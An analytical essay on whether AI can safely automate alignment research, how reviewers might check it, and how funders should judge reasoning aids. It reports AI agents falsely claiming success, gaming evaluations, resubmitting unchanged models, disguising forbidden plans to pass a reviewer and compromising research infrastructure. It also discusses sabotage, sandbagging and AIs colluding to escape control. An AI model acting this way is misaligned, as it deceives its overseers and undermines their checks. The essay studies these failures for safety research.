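One reason to take this risk is that there are few safety researchers. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, about 100 people worked full time on catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model, and about six times as many did by 2025. Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that this could be disastrous if AI labour speeds up the development of more powerful AI while safety work still depends on slow, scarce humans. The humans will run out of time unless little safety work is needed or developers hold back a great deal.

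Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team and now leads alignment science at Anthropic, made an influential case for automating alignment research. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), he writes that he used to think of alignment as a search for one permanent solution, but came to believe that people need only a "minimal viable product", an automated alignment researcher that helps them make progress faster. The AI would do most of the research and people would evaluate it, which he claims is a lot easier than doing the research.

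Checking isn't always easier than producing. Leike discussed two counterexamples in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. It is easier to encrypt a message than to break the encryption, and easier to sign your name than to tell whether a scribble is your signature. An audience member pointed out that digital signatures are the opposite, since anyone can verify one but only the holder of a secret key can make one. Leike claims that academic research, including alignment research, is easier to check than to produce.

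Leike left open how much easier it is to check work than to do it when there is no feedback from the real world. For example, reviewing a program may not be easier than writing it if the reviewer can't run it. Someone who has to judge whether an AI is safe before releasing it is in a similar position, so the question is important.

Carlsmith makes Leike's goal more precise. He wants AI that safely performs every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building this can't be harder than building a safe superintelligence, so if people could build the superintelligence without help, they could also build the automated researcher, which would speed up the remaining work. It might even let them succeed where they would have failed alone.

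He also expects AI to become capable of alignment research in time. An AI that could escape human control could probably do expert alignment research, partly because it would eventually have to solve the alignment problem for itself. So somebody will probably have an AI that could do the research before any AI escapes. The difficulty is getting it to do the research honestly and well.

Carlsmith is most optimistic about work that experiments or formal proofs can check. He thinks much alignment research resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. An example is testing whether a training method makes a model lie less often on a given test. Asking whether a model that is honest on the test would stay honest if it had real power is closer to what he calls conceptual research, where people evaluate answers mainly by thinking about them, which he considers a weak check.

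His plan is to automate the experimental work first and use it to improve the checks on everything else. Automated researchers could run huge numbers of experiments on debate, how training generalises and ways to detect schemers. People would then have better tools for judging conceptual work when AI begins to produce it.

Experimental and conceptual alignment work are not cleanly divided. In *Three types of automated alignment work* (Forethought, November 2026), Cotton-Barratt classes benchmark design as conceptual research, although researchers currently do it alongside their experiments and often find it the hardest part. If he is right, an AI could run every experiment a laboratory asks for, and people would still have to decide what to measure. He thinks experimental work needs no special support, because it takes nearly the same skills as ordinary AI development and companies will automate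 those anyway. He would put the effort into deciding which metrics the experiments should target.

### Whether people would recognise good research

Wentworth doubts that people could supervise an automated alignment researcher, because they don't know which questions would reveal whether it has handled all the major safety problems. Yudkowsky's criticism of amplification also applies here, since people who follow an alignment scheme they don't understand can't tell whether it serves a good purpose.

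One reply is that if people can't recognise a good solution, they couldn't solve alignment by themselves either, since human researchers have to judge their own ideas as they go. Carlsmith gives this reply some weight but sees a gap in it. People who assess a colleague's work usually have good evidence that the colleague is trying to get the right answer, and they can rely on that evidence where they can't follow every step, as a reader does with a textbook on string theory. They may have no such evidence about an AI. He also grants that human experts disagree about which existing alignment research is good.

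The kind of mistake reviewers make also matters. Suppose an AI writes 100 proposals, of which ten are sound, and a reviewer accepts 80% of the sound ones and 10% of the unsound ones. She is right 89% of the time, yet she accepts more unsound proposals (nine) than sound ones (eight). If developers then train the AI to write proposals that she accepts, it may learn to write unsound ones that she mistakes for sound. If she comes to accept 30% of the unsound proposals, she will accept 27 of them along with the eight sound ones.

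She can be much stricter, because an AI can always write more proposals. If she accepted only 20% of the sound ones and 1% of the unsound ones, she would get about two sound proposals for every unsound one. This helps only if proposals that meet her stricter standard are more likely to be sound. If she favors polish or a familiar style of argument, being stricter will lead her to accept the most persuasive errors.

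There are already signs that training for approval can lead models to make false claims of success. Bowkis and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5, when given impossible coding tasks, claimed to have completed them 29% of the time. People can catch those false claims by running the code, but they might miss an equally false claim about what an experiment implies for safety, and Leike's argument is weakest for claims of that kind.

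### A tool whose users don't know the dangers

Another of Wentworth's objections applies even to an AI that does exactly what it is asked. In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* (2020), he imagines asking a language model for a cheap fusion generator that he could build in his garage. The design works, and he shares it online. But the generator is easy to turn into a bomb, so anyone can now build a thermonuclear weapon at home. The model would have told him this if he had asked, but he didn't think to.

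He concludes that the more useful a tool is, the less its users can be relied on to use it safely. A table saw is safe if its operator uses it safely, and the ways to get hurt are fairly obvious. But powerful AI is most valuable on problems too complicated for people to understand, where they also won't know what could go wrong.

The same could happen at the laboratory. A researcher asks for a training method that stops models from lying on a set of tests, and the aid supplies one. The method works by making the model better at recognising tests. The aid doesn't mention this because she doesn't ask, and she uses the method on the next model.

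Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, answered that anything could cause harm, so it isn't enough to show that a particular tool could. Wentworth replied that his point was about design, because a designer has to get something right only once, while users have to get it right every time. For example, pilots of one aircraft kept retracting the landing gear as they came in to land, because its lever was identical to the flap lever beside it. Putting a small rubber wheel on the gear lever solved the problem.

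Shah thought this was still too strong. People have become better at avoiding accidents, partly by using tools such as debuggers, which help programmers find mistakes, and AI could help in the same way. If people run fewer and fewer risks as they learn, the total number they ever run may stay limited.

Suppose each risky use of an aid has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in disaster. With 100 such uses a year, the chance of at least one disaster in 30 years is about 95%. If the number of risky uses instead halves every year, the total never exceeds 200, and the chance stays below about 18%. Shah's reply is therefore strong if people learn quickly from minor accidents, though an 18% chance of disaster is still worryingly high. The reply is much weaker if the first serious accident is one people can't recover from.

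A commenter, Abram Demski, suggested the AI should help only when it believes the user understands what the result would mean. In the fusion case, it would keep talking to the user until he had considered the bomb. The laboratory's aid would have to volunteer that its method only taught the model to recognise tests. This is a good feature, but it moves part of the responsibility for safety from the user to the AI. The developers would then have to show that the AI reliably notices and reports dangers.

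### Relying on an AI scientist

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, thinks researchers should use AI in safety research but shouldn't count on it to solve the problem. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), he criticises a plan in which developers build an expert AI researcher, have it solve alignment, and only then release powerful AI. He expects AI to be doing high-stakes work throughout society before a truly superhuman safety researcher exists, because AI abilities improve unevenly and many companies deploy them as they appear.

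Events so far fit his prediction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher, but AI agents were causing serious trouble at least 20 months before that. In July 2026, the company shut down part of its training system after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

Carlsmith would dispute little of this. He lists running out of time as one way automation could fail even after the automated researcher exists, and he thinks developers must slow down to prevent it. Barak would rather always spend a fixed, sufficiently large share of computing power on safety than plan to do the safety work first and everything else later.

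Barak also argues that making AI safe will take many layers of protection rather than a brilliant idea, and that some of these layers have to be in place before an AI scientist can be of any use. He compares this to computer security, where discovering a flaw in a program does little good without a system for sending out fixes. Good practice also spreads slowly. Experts knew of weaknesses in MD5, a method for checking that data has not changed, in 1996, and practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems still used it in 2020.

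This part of the argument doesn't count against Leike, who had already given up looking for a single permanent solution. But an automated researcher can achieve only so much, however good its ideas are, if companies take years to adopt them.

An AI that does alignment research might also speed up the development of dangerous AI. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* warns that companies will have commercial reasons to use a powerful research tool on everything, and notes that Leike acknowledged this downside in 2022. Cotton-Barratt's view that companies will automate experiments anyway partly answers this concern, but it doesn't justify an aid that makes that automation happen sooner.

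### What AI researchers achieved in 2026

The most favourable results come from Anthropic's tests of its own models. In an early experiment, a weak model had to teach a stronger one to judge which of two chat responses was better. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that two human researchers recovered 23% of the stronger model's potential in seven days. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 raised this to 97% in five more days, for about $18,000.

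The method did not carry over well. It scored 94% on mathematics but only 47% on code, and Anthropic found no statistically significant improvement when it tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4, a model it sells. The copies of Claude had also repeatedly tried to game the evaluation.

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) published a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten known problems in small open models, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's false belief).

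For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. Another copy of Claude checked the code for cheating, and then the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes. A separate evaluator scored the trained model on three to five public benchmarks. The agents then shared their results and tried again.

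Each method was measured by the share of the possible improvement it achieved on each benchmark, and its score was the geometric mean of those shares. A method that achieved 80% of the possible improvement on two benchmarks but none on a third therefore scored zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly harmed the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

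Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad* reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. For each of the ten problems, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements generally held up in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour and in models up to 4.7 times larger.

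For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each and contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. Running five agents for 48 hours cost about $960, at about $4 an hour each for the model and not counting the computing power for training, while one researcher cost up to $1,200 for eight hours.

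The contest was unequal, as Chen and colleagues say. The researchers could not revise their ideas after submitting them, whereas the agents tried roughly 150 methods per problem and kept the best. Taking the highest of 150 noisy scores also exaggerates the agents' result. On three of the seven problems, no human idea scored above zero without harming the model's other abilities, and a few rounds of feedback might have fixed that.

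Chen and colleagues ran a fairer comparison to test whether human guidance helped the agents. They started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well, so the agents seem to need little help finding a method on problems with a good benchmark.

The agents did need people to choose the benchmarks. When agents worked towards a single benchmark, their methods failed to generalise, so much of the study's success depended on a varied set of tests that people had selected and validated beforehand. This supports Cotton-Barratt's decision to treat benchmark design as a separate and harder problem. Anthropic announced the study as *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), but the paper's title refers only to "well-characterized" failures, which describes the evidence better.

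Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, agents copied the format of a benchmark in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the cheats became a reported result. But Claude Opus 4.8 made the final judgment about what counted as cheating, and it may have shared the agents' blind spots because the same model powered them. The agents also weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

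OpenAI's results are self-reported too. It announced in September that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In August, its research staff used 3.1 working days of agent time for every day of human work.

Its figures also show how much people still do. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. Over the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge which tasks had succeeded and left out cases with an uncertain outcome. If hard-to-judge research is more likely to have an uncertain outcome, the success rates are least informative about that research, which matters most here.

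The best independent evidence is less favourable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished, human-written papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting data that differ from a model's training data. The agents, again based on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

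They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled nearly all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, without help, which most experts surveyed beforehand had not expected. But their research judgement was poor. They tested promising ideas on small, artificial datasets, gave them up too soon, and presented the weak negative results as findings. One planned to explore for about 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. Each left more than half its money unspent.

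The agents could also ask for AI reviews of their drafts. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the faults that the human experts found later. But it listed the serious faults among many trivial ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. A more lenient reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that recommendation too much weight.

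Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and the reviewers, who had already answered the question in their own way, knew that an AI had written the work. Still, a repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in much the same ways, and the scores were so low that reviewer bias is unlikely to explain them.

The two studies of Claude Opus 4.8 have compatible results. The model did better than experienced researchers' first ideas when a program could score every attempt, but failed when it had to decide for itself what would count as an answer. Carlsmith made roughly this distinction in 2025. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some newer models, which may already do better on open questions.

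The evidence for Leike's claim about checking is mixed. The human reviewers easily recognised bad research, and even the AI reviewer did, although both papers were bad, so we don't know whether it would have recognised a good one. But the human reviewers had spent months on the same questions and knew what a good answer looked like, which nobody does for an unsolved alignment problem. The papers were also obviously poor. As agents improve, reviewers will have to find the flaws in work that looks right, and neither study tested whether they can.

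### Handing the research over

Carlsmith uses "hand-off" for the point at which people no longer play a meaningful part in keeping automated research safe or good. Using an expert-level AI researcher doesn't require a hand-off, because people could let it work without interruption, read its results as they arrive, and step in only when they see a problem. But if they can't see the problems, this doesn't protect them, and they have handed off the research in practice, even if that isn't the laboratory's official procedure.

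Once the aid does the alignment research itself, developers need much the same evidence about it as about a candidate safe AI. They have to rule out sabotage and deliberately poor work, as well as the unintentional errors that go unnoticed, which worry Bowkis and colleagues. Good results on checkable tasks won't be enough. Mistakes may also carry forward if each generation of AIs doing the research certifies the next.

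Developers have begun to try this on a small scale. In another part of their study, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. Training on the best set, which had only about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on an automated audit of the ten problems. The version Anthropic released closed 72%.

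Here, instead of advising people, Sonnet produced training examples that changed how the other model behaved, and an automated audit determined which set was best. Anthropic could check the outcome against its own released model, but a laboratory working on a model more capable than any it had already aligned would have no such model for comparison. Cotton-Barratt warns that if people become better at training aligned systems than at measuring alignment, choosing whatever scores best could produce a worse result than following their best judgement about training.

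He thinks that automating conceptual research well would come close to solving the whole problem, since the AI could then work out how to do the rest and how confident to be in it. Until then, he thinks the main purpose of automating the other work is to keep AI systems safe enough to avoid a catastrophe. Experimental aids can therefore do valuable work that people can still partly check. But people would most need to trust the AI with the conceptual research, which is also the work they would most like to hand over.

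## Whether projects that build only reasoning aids need separate evaluation

Some projects deliberately stop well short of that hand-over and build only reasoning aids. Anyone deciding whether to fund or adopt such a tool could ask the same questions they would ask about a candidate safe AI, or use a different set. The choice matters because the two sets of questions often lead to opposite conclusions about the same system.

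### Two lists of criteria

Evaluators of an AI proposed as a safe design must ask how badly it could behave, whether it would stay safe once it became more capable than its overseers, and whether it is competitive enough to replace unsafe systems. Evaluators of a reasoning aid start with uplift, meaning how much better or faster people do a task with the aid than without it. They also need to know whether users catch the aid's errors, who adopts it, and whether it helps alignment research more than it helps people make AI more capable.

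| | Candidate safe AI | Reasoning aid |
|---|---|---|
| Main measure | The worst it would do, including in situations nobody has tested | How much better people's conclusions are with it than without it |
| Mistakes | Must be too rare or too minor to cause a disaster | Must be ones that users usually catch |
| As AI improves | Must stay safe beyond human ability | Needs a new test with each new model and group of users |
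| Who has to adopt it | Developers who would otherwise use unsafe AI | People whose decisions affect alignment |
| Effect on AI development | Performs well enough, at low enough cost, to replace unsafe AI | Speeds up alignment more than dangerous capabilities |

Suppose a researcher misjudges one safety question in ten when working alone and one in twenty with an aid. The aid halves her errors, so it is probably worth having. An AI that ran a laboratory's computers with the same one-in-twenty error rate would make 500 wrong decisions in every 10,000, and any of them might let a dangerous system out.

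Elicit shows how poorly each list fits the other use. In Lau and Golder's tests, it found fewer than half of the relevant studies. That would rule out a system that had to be right without supervision, but a researcher who knows about the problem can run a second search. Elicit's many users count in its favour as an aid, at least if some of them work on alignment, but they don't make it a better design for safe AI.

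The evaluation for a reasoning aid isn't just an easier version of the one for a safe AI design, because a tool can be harmless and still not help anyone reason better. In Recchia and colleagues' study of online research, GPT-4's list of things to look up did not improve people's accuracy, but it would have passed a safety evaluation.

### Wei Dai's "success stories"

In 2019 Wei Dai compared five "success stories", or ways AI safety research might lead to a good future. He had noticed that researchers who said their goal was safe AI did not always mean the same thing. One of his stories, the research assistant, is close to a reasoning aid.

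| Story | What the AI does | Autonomy | Difficulty | Reliance on human safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign singleton | Takes over the world and runs it according to human values | High | Very high | Low |
| Pivotal tool | Performs one decisive act, then waits for instructions | Low | Medium | High |
| Corrigible contender | Acts on its users' short-term preferences and competes with other AIs | Medium | High | High |
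| Interim quality-of-life improver | Cures diseases and solves other problems while governments hold back more advanced AI | Low | Low | Medium |
| Research assistant | Helps a project that is ahead of its rivals to extend its lead | Low | Low | Medium |

"Difficulty" is Wei Dai's estimate of how hard each story's safety problems are, and "reliance on human safety" is roughly how much the outcome depends on people having sound judgement and values. He called both ratings subjective.

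The research assistant looks attractive in this table, but it is the only one of the five that he describes as paving the way to another, "more definitive" success. Its low difficulty covers only the assistant, and somebody still has to build whatever comes next. Suppose a plan for a safe AI has a 10% chance of working, and an aid with a 90% chance of working would, if it worked, raise the plan's chance to 12%. The aid then adds 1.8 percentage points to the chance of a good outcome. An evaluator who compared the aid's 90% with the plan's 10% would overrate the aid, because the plan can still fail even if the aid works perfectly.

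Wei Dai also assumed that only a few people would have access to the assistant. In his scenario, it belongs to a project that already has a lead, and he allows it to help with either safety or capability research because both can extend that lead and so give the project more time. This reasoning doesn't apply to a product like Elicit, which anyone can use. If a public tool speeds up capability research at every company, no careful project gains time from it.

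Readers disputed some of the ratings, mainly those for reliance on human safety. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, thought the pivotal tool deserved a low rating because he imagined competent, careful people using it to remove the danger for good. Another reader replied that careful users make human failings less likely to cause trouble, but the plan still depends on people just as much. Another suggestion was to lower the corrigible contender from high to medium, since it would follow people's actual preferences, not only their expressed ones. Krueger said he couldn't fill in the row himself without knowing what "human safety" covered.

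The same ambiguity affects the research assistant's rating, though nobody challenged it. If the row measures how much depends on people, an aid that leaves them every decision should get "high". Wei Dai's "medium" makes more sense for his broader category, which includes AIs that do research themselves. If the row instead measures how likely people are to go wrong, the answer depends on the users, and experimenters can measure it. An evaluator needs both figures, because an aid for choosing a restaurant may mislead its users as often as an aid for approving a new training method, but only a mistake about the training method could be catastrophic.

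### The case for a single standard

Research on the two uses shares many experiments, which is one reason to evaluate them together. A reader of Wei Dai's comparison thought AI safety was at such an early stage that most technical work could contribute to most of the stories. The reply was that this is true to some extent, but a lot of research makes much more sense under one story than under the others. For example, work on safe oracles (AI systems that only answer questions) is mostly useful for the pivotal tool story.

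Experiments on assisted judgement test this argument well because they bear on both uses. In Recchia and colleagues' conversation study, questioning the model gave people an uplift of 16 points. Someone who wants a reasoning aid could be fairly pleased with that, although copying the model's answers would have worked even better. But training a model on the same participants' verdicts would have rewarded nearly two-thirds of the model's errors. People evaluating the two uses can therefore share an experiment, but they have to take different numbers from it and may reach opposite conclusions.

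Much of the other evidence is relevant to only one of the two evaluations. Experiments on judges support only a small part of Buhl and colleagues' safety case. Whether a model deliberately performed below its ability during training matters a great deal for a candidate safe AI, but less for an aid whose usefulness people have measured directly, unless the model could behave differently once the measuring stopped. Figures on how many alignment researchers use a tool are almost no help in evaluating safety.

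A more serious objection is that a strong enough aid needs the same guarantees as a candidate safe AI, because people can no longer check it. This is right, but an unchanged aid can also come to need those guarantees if people check it less. Suppose an aid gives a laboratory 100 safety verdicts a year, five of them wrong, and a researcher catches 60% of the wrong verdicts she reads. In the first year she reads all 100, so two errors get through. By the third year she trusts the aid and reads only ten, chosen at random. On average, 4.7 errors now get through, and the aid alone decides the 90 cases she doesn't read.

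An evaluation from the first year would miss later changes in how people use a reasoning aid, so evaluators have to judge the aid as people currently use it. A funder could make this a condition of a grant and require the builders to report what share of the aid's verdicts users read and how many planted errors users catch. If either figure fell too far, or if someone began to train another model on the verdicts, the project would have to meet the standards for a candidate safe AI or go back to closer checking.

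Separate standards could also let weak projects avoid the test they would fail. A team that can't show its system is safe could call it a reasoning aid, and a team whose tool helps nobody could call it safety research. But this is more a reason to make each project choose a standard than to apply the same one to all of them. A team that claims its tool improves reasoning should have to measure the improvement. That requirement would be demanding if funders enforced it, because there seems to be no published trial in which a tool led alignment researchers to better conclusions.

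On balance, the case for separate criteria is stronger, provided the criteria depend on how people use a system and not on what its builders call it. A project with both aims, as Ought had, would have to meet each set of criteria for the claims it makes under that aim.

### How funders have judged these projects

Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, gave Ought $525,000 in 2018. Ought's mission was to use machine learning to "help people think", and its founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, believed that people would ultimately use AI to deliberate and make wise decisions. But Open Philanthropy justified the grant as safety research. It considered work on deliberation and amplification an important and neglected approach to AI safety, and trusted the judgement of Christiano, who was excited about Ought's plans.

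Open Philanthropy planned to ask Ought six questions at a yearly check-in, about hiring, research, implementation, testing, whether other researchers were noticing the work or building on it, and whether any important plans had changed. None was about whether anyone reasoned better with Ought's help. The programme officer leaned strongly towards renewing the grant if the research looked impressive to Open Philanthropy and its technical advisers, and considered other measures of success less important at that stage.

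These were sensible questions for an organisation with no product, and expert opinion may be the best guide to early research. But the expert opinion in this case wasn't very independent. Christiano, whose ideas Ought was testing, was both a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and a donor to Ought. Measuring uplift would have given the funder some evidence that didn't depend on people who already believed in the approach.

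Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)* gives similar reasons for a further grant of $1,593,333 in January 2020. It describes Ought as researching factored cognition (another name for decomposition), which Open Philanthropy considered relevant to alignment. A committee set the amount by combining its members' judgements. By then Ought had ended its experiments with film reviews and turned to the tool that became Elicit, so the reasons for the grant fitted its past work better than its future work.

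A month later, Ought (2020) announced donations of $3.8 million, with about $2.6 million from Open Philanthropy and $900,000 from Christiano. It described its donors as taking a "hits-based" approach, in which funders accept many failures for the sake of a few large successes. A funder can take that approach to either kind of project. Only the finished system has to meet a worst-case standard, so it may be reasonable to pay for nine safety schemes that fail to find one that works. But the funder still needs some way to recognise a success, which looks quite different for a useful tool than for a safe design.

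By 2025 the funding programmes had moved further apart. Open Philanthropy offered roughly $40 million that year for technical safety research in 21 areas. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* included stress tests of oversight methods such as debate, to find out whether misaligned AIs could collude to escape human control. Such tests are designed to find the worst that a system could do, as an evaluation of a candidate safe AI should be.

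Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, had different judges and criteria for its reasoning tools programme, as described in its *Request for Proposals*. Its Forecasting team planned to give $8–10 million to projects on AI for forecasting and "sound reasoning", such as fact-checkers and tools that find errors in an argument. The team mainly asked how likely a project was to succeed and how much it could affect high-stakes decisions. Applicants could strengthen their case by showing that decision-makers wanted the tool, which is a test of adoption. The team was also interested in funding studies that measure uplift directly, by testing how much better informed people are after they talk to a model.

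Coefficient Giving took the risk of speeding up AI capabilities seriously, but it assessed that risk for the programme as a whole rather than making it a criterion for each project. It thought the net effect was more likely to be good because the sums were modest, the projects would improve particular tasks more than the underlying models, and the tools would make models more transparent and truthful. The first reason is weak because a small programme has small effects on both capabilities and safety, so its size doesn't show which it helps more.

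The separate programme did not last. In February 2026, soon after applications closed, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and would probably support fewer of the proposals than planned. It now makes its main forecasting grants through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. Forecasting projects may now have to compete with ordinary safety research on the same terms, which would be closer to a single standard. The category still exists, though, in a call for programmes and events. CSDE's *Coefficient Giving* (2026), a notice from a research centre at the University of Washington, shows that the call lists "AI for epistemics" (tools that help people work out what is true) separately from forecasting.

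Other funders have no such category. The Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds launched in 2026 with about $1 million, focuses on technical safety and governance, and lists forecasting among the areas that support them. An applicant with a reasoning aid would probably have to present it as support for technical safety or governance.

The clearest attempt to judge reasoning aids by how well they help people reason comes from the Future of Life Foundation (FLF). In 2025 it offered a 12-week fellowship on AI for human reasoning, which it thought could be decisive in averting existential risk. In 2026, FLF's *Lab Leaks, Black Holes, and Eggs* offered about $200,000 in prizes for ways of using AI to investigate difficult questions. The three test cases were the origin of COVID-19, whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole, and whether eggs are good for you.

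The first of seven headings in the scoring guide, *Judging Criteria*, is "epistemic uplift". To score well, an entry has to help a thoughtful person reason better than an off-the-shelf AI research tool would. This is a good baseline because it separates what the new tool adds from what the underlying model could already do, and Recchia and colleagues' results show how easily people can confuse the two. Judges also have to try each tool on a question they are curious about, not just read its description. Another heading covers whether a method holds up against deliberately misleading sources.

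A judge who finds a tool enlightening may not have become more accurate, just as METR's programmers were wrong to think that AI had made them faster. The COVID-19 case can't test whether a tool improves accuracy, because there is no agreed answer. Six statistical analyses of the same evidence reached conclusions that differed by 23 orders of magnitude. The black-hole case would be a better test, since FLF regards the question as essentially closed. Evaluators could plant a false step in the safety argument and count how many users found it with each tool.

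FLF also hopes to use the winning tools to set its own strategy, and it thinks good ones could redirect millions of dollars a year. That would at least be a real test of adoption. But none of FLF's seven headings covers whether a tool would help alignment more than capabilities.

Its preference for general methods may work against that aim. FLF scores entries on whether they would work on new questions, and Coefficient Giving expected most of its projects to apply to decision-making in general. This is reasonable because a general tool can help with problems nobody has foreseen, but the same tool can also help people work out how to make AI more powerful.

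### When an aid speeds up both sides

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that even a small speed-up can matter if it changes which developments come first. If AI can automate safety research early enough relative to capabilities research, safety methods may keep up with the systems they have to control. Forethought thinks that about 30% of the people working on existential risk should already be trying to speed up helpful applications. That would be a large shift for a field with no agreed way to tell whether such a project helps.

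A calculation with invented numbers shows what a project would have to achieve. Suppose alignment needs ten more years of work at the present pace, and AI that would be catastrophic if misaligned is eight years away. If a new aid makes half of the alignment work four times as fast, that half takes 1.25 years instead of five. The other half still takes five years, so alignment takes 6.25 years in total, and the research is 1.6 times as fast overall.

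The aid also makes capability research 1.3 times as fast, so dangerous AI arrives in 6.15 years, and alignment research still finishes about five weeks after that.

If the aid speeds up alignment by a factor a and capabilities by a factor c, alignment finishes first only when

10/a < 8/c, which is the same as a/c > 1.25.

In the example, a/c is 1.6/1.3, or about 1.23. The table compares this aid with some alternatives.

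| Aid | Alignment speed-up | Capability speed-up | Alignment ready | Dangerous AI arrives | Alignment is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 10 years | 8 years | 2 years late |
| Helps both equally | 1.6 | 1.6 | 6.25 years | 5 years | 15 months late |
| The example | 1.6 | 1.3 | 6.25 years | 6.15 years | 5 weeks late |
| Mostly for safety researchers | 1.6 | 1.1 | 6.25 years | 7.27 years | 1 year early |

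An aid that helps both sides equally never changes their order, however powerful it is. Ought replied that a very useful Elicit would help safety research too, which is the case in the second row. Restricting who can use the aid, as in Wei Dai's story, may do more good than improving it.

The part of alignment that the aid can't speed up also limits how much the aid can help. Even if the aid did its half of the work instantly, the other half would still take five years, so alignment would finish first only if the aid sped up capabilities by less than 1.6 times. If Cotton-Barratt is right that companies will automate experiments anyway and that conceptual research is the bottleneck, an aid for conceptual work is more valuable than one would expect from its effect on an average researcher's day.

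The aid's arrival date also matters. If the same aid arrives in four years, alignment has six years of work left and capabilities have four, so the aid must speed up alignment more than 1.5 times as much as capabilities for alignment to finish first. It doesn't, and alignment would finish about eight months late instead of five weeks. This supports Forethought's case for starting early, although some ratios are too low however early the aid arrives.

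Evaluators also have to compare the outcome with what would happen without the project, and credit the project only with the difference. Forethought expects companies to build the most obviously profitable tools soon after they become possible, so a project might bring one forward by only a few weeks or months. Suppose a company would have released an equally good aid one year later. Without the project, alignment would be about three months late. With it, alignment is five weeks late, but dangerous AI arrives 12 weeks sooner.

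Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, suggest weighing the benefit of having a tool earlier against how much better prepared the world would be if AI in general arrived later. They expect the choice to be easy for tools far from AI research, such as software that helps people negotiate, because these would hardly affect the pace of AI progress. The choice is harder for tools that automate research, since methods developed in one field may help automate another. Most aids for alignment researchers are of this second kind.

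Nobody can measure the speed-ups accurately enough to apply the formula directly. If the aid in the example made its half of the work 4.5 times as fast instead of four times, alignment would finish about two weeks early. METR's second trial couldn't establish whether AI saved programmers any time. A funder that demanded proof of a ratio above 1.25 would therefore never fund anything. The funder can still ask about things that plainly affect the ratio, such as whether the tool helps with tasks that only safety researchers do, whether those researchers get it first, and whether its builders will publish methods that others could use to improve AI in general.

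The calculation also counts it as failure if alignment comes second, whether by two years or five weeks. The aid in the example prevents the catastrophe if developers would wait three months for alignment, but if they would never wait, it makes things worse by bringing the catastrophe nearly two years closer. Coefficient Giving wanted its tools to reach the executives and officials who make such decisions, and an aid that persuaded them to wait when waiting was right could matter more than one that sped up research.
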